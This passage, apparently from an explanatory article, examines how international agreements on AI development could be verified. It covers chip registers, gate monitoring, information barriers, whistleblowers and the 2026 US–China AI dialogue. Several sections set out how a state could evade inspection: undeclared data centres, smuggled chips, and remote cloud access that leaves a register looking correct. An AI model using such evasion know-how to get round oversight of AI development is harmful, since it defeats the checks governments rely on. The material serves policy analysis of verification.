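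A neutral body might judge these cases more credibly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, the AMC Insights article that proposed a global monitoring network. They found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, but bilateral treaties did so 4.9% of the time. They argue that a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. A third party's computer would therefore be useful in a US–China agreement, but it would be unusual for a bilateral treaty.

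Recruiting the staff would be difficult too. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors of nuclear and chemical facilities earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Warheads and chips that nobody declares

Even a perfect barrier tests only what the host presents. A state could submit every declared warhead for inspection, pass every time and keep others in an undeclared bunker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration, in which every entry is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. An information barrier can help confirm that a declaration is correct, but it cannot detect a hidden warhead or data centre that makes the declaration incomplete.

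A cheat will choose whichever part of the system is easiest to evade. If the checking room would catch a violation 95% of the time but searches would find a hidden site only 30% of the time, a cheat would use a hidden site. The overall chance of detection would then be about 30%, and improving the information barrier would not raise it.

Many chips may already be beyond the reach of inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a powerful NVIDIA chip, into China. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, 100,000 of them in one data centre would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so a state would have to collect or connect them first.

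Researchers who think tracking is possible point to the supply chain. Daley notes that chip production is concentrated and that large clusters need a lot of power, networking and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking chips from the factory to their destruction. An inspector could pick serial numbers at random from a register and ask the owners to show the chips. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

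Inspectors could also watch the gates of a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves as highly feasible within two years, and cites the START treaty as a precedent. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Both methods need a known starting point, such as a factory, a gate or a register.

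Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, doubt that governments can control the supply of chips. They cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. With cloud access, no chip has to cross a border, so a register of owners would look correct while a foreign customer used the chips remotely.

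Some supporters of an agreement share part of this doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that chips companies have already sold will be difficult to register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that tracking through a chip's built-in software is not enough on its own, and that current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state.

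A register of American chips would also leave out the chips China makes itself, so an agreement would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

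Tracking is therefore much more promising for future chips than for existing ones. Existing chips will lose value as faster ones appear, but every year without a register adds more chips that inspectors cannot account for.

Finding hidden sites would require other evidence. Satellites can miss a data centre that is underground or underwater, and a state could divide the work among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore relies partly on employees to report secret projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%.

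Independence is the weak assumption, because a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors hold private meetings of equal length with many employees, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. It also acknowledges that AI may reduce the number of people a secret project needs, and so the number who could report it.

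Intelligence agencies would also search, whether or not a treaty mentioned them. Several arms control treaties made this easier by banning interference with satellites and other national surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses, all in bilateral treaties. They would include similar protection in a multilateral AI treaty, since individual countries will probably still do some of the monitoring of power use and chip sales themselves.

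### Why a government might still refuse

Better technology does not determine how much uncertainty a government will accept. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government based its number on a scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

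He fears a feedback loop in AI verification. A government that worries about spying restricts what inspectors can learn. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents at home use to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the worry about spying. Better analysis can make the loop worse, because it helps inspectors detect violations but also helps them infer secrets from harmless data.

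Daley wants designers to make the evidence of compliance separable from everything else, a property he calls "filterability". They would test what repeated answers reveal, limit how long the inspector keeps data, and let the host check how the inspector handled it. He also wants rival states to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban over two decades, but he thinks AI testing would need much shorter cycles.

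He criticizes easy optimism about verification, not verification itself. He thinks an agreement to declare large training runs is plausible if both governments mainly want to avoid surprises. But he accepts that a country expecting a lasting lead from AI would have little reason to take part, and a checking room would not change that.

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject AI arms control altogether. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing equipment and expertise instead. They also claim that meaningful verification is almost impossible against a hostile government, because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing email within hours,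 without any change in inventory.

That example shows why counting chips is not enough, but Dodge and Hochberg's article does not discuss network taps, replay or information barriers, which are ways to check what the chips did. The article is therefore weak evidence that verification is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument and the examples of chip smuggling.

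Their evidence about smuggling also raises doubts about their own policy. Denying chips to China and tracking them for a treaty both require governments to know where the chips go. If stricter enforcement could make export controls work, as they believe, it could also make tracking more reliable.

Their political objection is harder to answer. After the First World War, other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. A correct red light would be equally useless if nobody acted on it. The Trilateral Initiative also depended on political will, and ended before anyone could use its equipment in an inspection.

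Harack's reply is more about secrecy than enforcement. Both sides can examine every byte of a program and design it to retain nothing. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it if the United States or China seriously tried to break it. For more sensitive work, he suggests a secure data centre that both sides oversee, where the host would bring its records to be checked against the earlier hashes.

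Cankaya's design puts a checking room in every monitored data centre so that no secrets have to be moved, but he recognises that each additional room is another place where information could leak. A few shared centres would be easier to guard, although each would hold secrets from more places and the host would have to transport its data there safely.

Both designs protect individual records, but they do much less to hide the patterns Daley describes. An inspector could learn a company's schedule from a long series of truthful pass or fail answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* leaves enforcement to governments, which could respond with sanctions, export controls or their own non-compliance. The paper also predicts that a severe crisis could make rivals more willing to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

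### US–China talks in November 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not announced any plan to inspect each other's chips. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to the White House, they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI in general "superintelligence", or SI.

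The American position has been inconsistent. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal alongside a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. By 11 November, Bessent was saying the United States had established the dialogue with China. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the other aims as preventing misunderstandings, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

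President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

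Competition continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Among the subjects announced for the US–China dialogue, the exchange of testing practices is the closest to verification, because both sides would have to agree on a safety test before a device could report whether a model had passed it. Official work on the technical methods is happening outside that dialogue, including the UK AI Security Institute's demonstration and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief.
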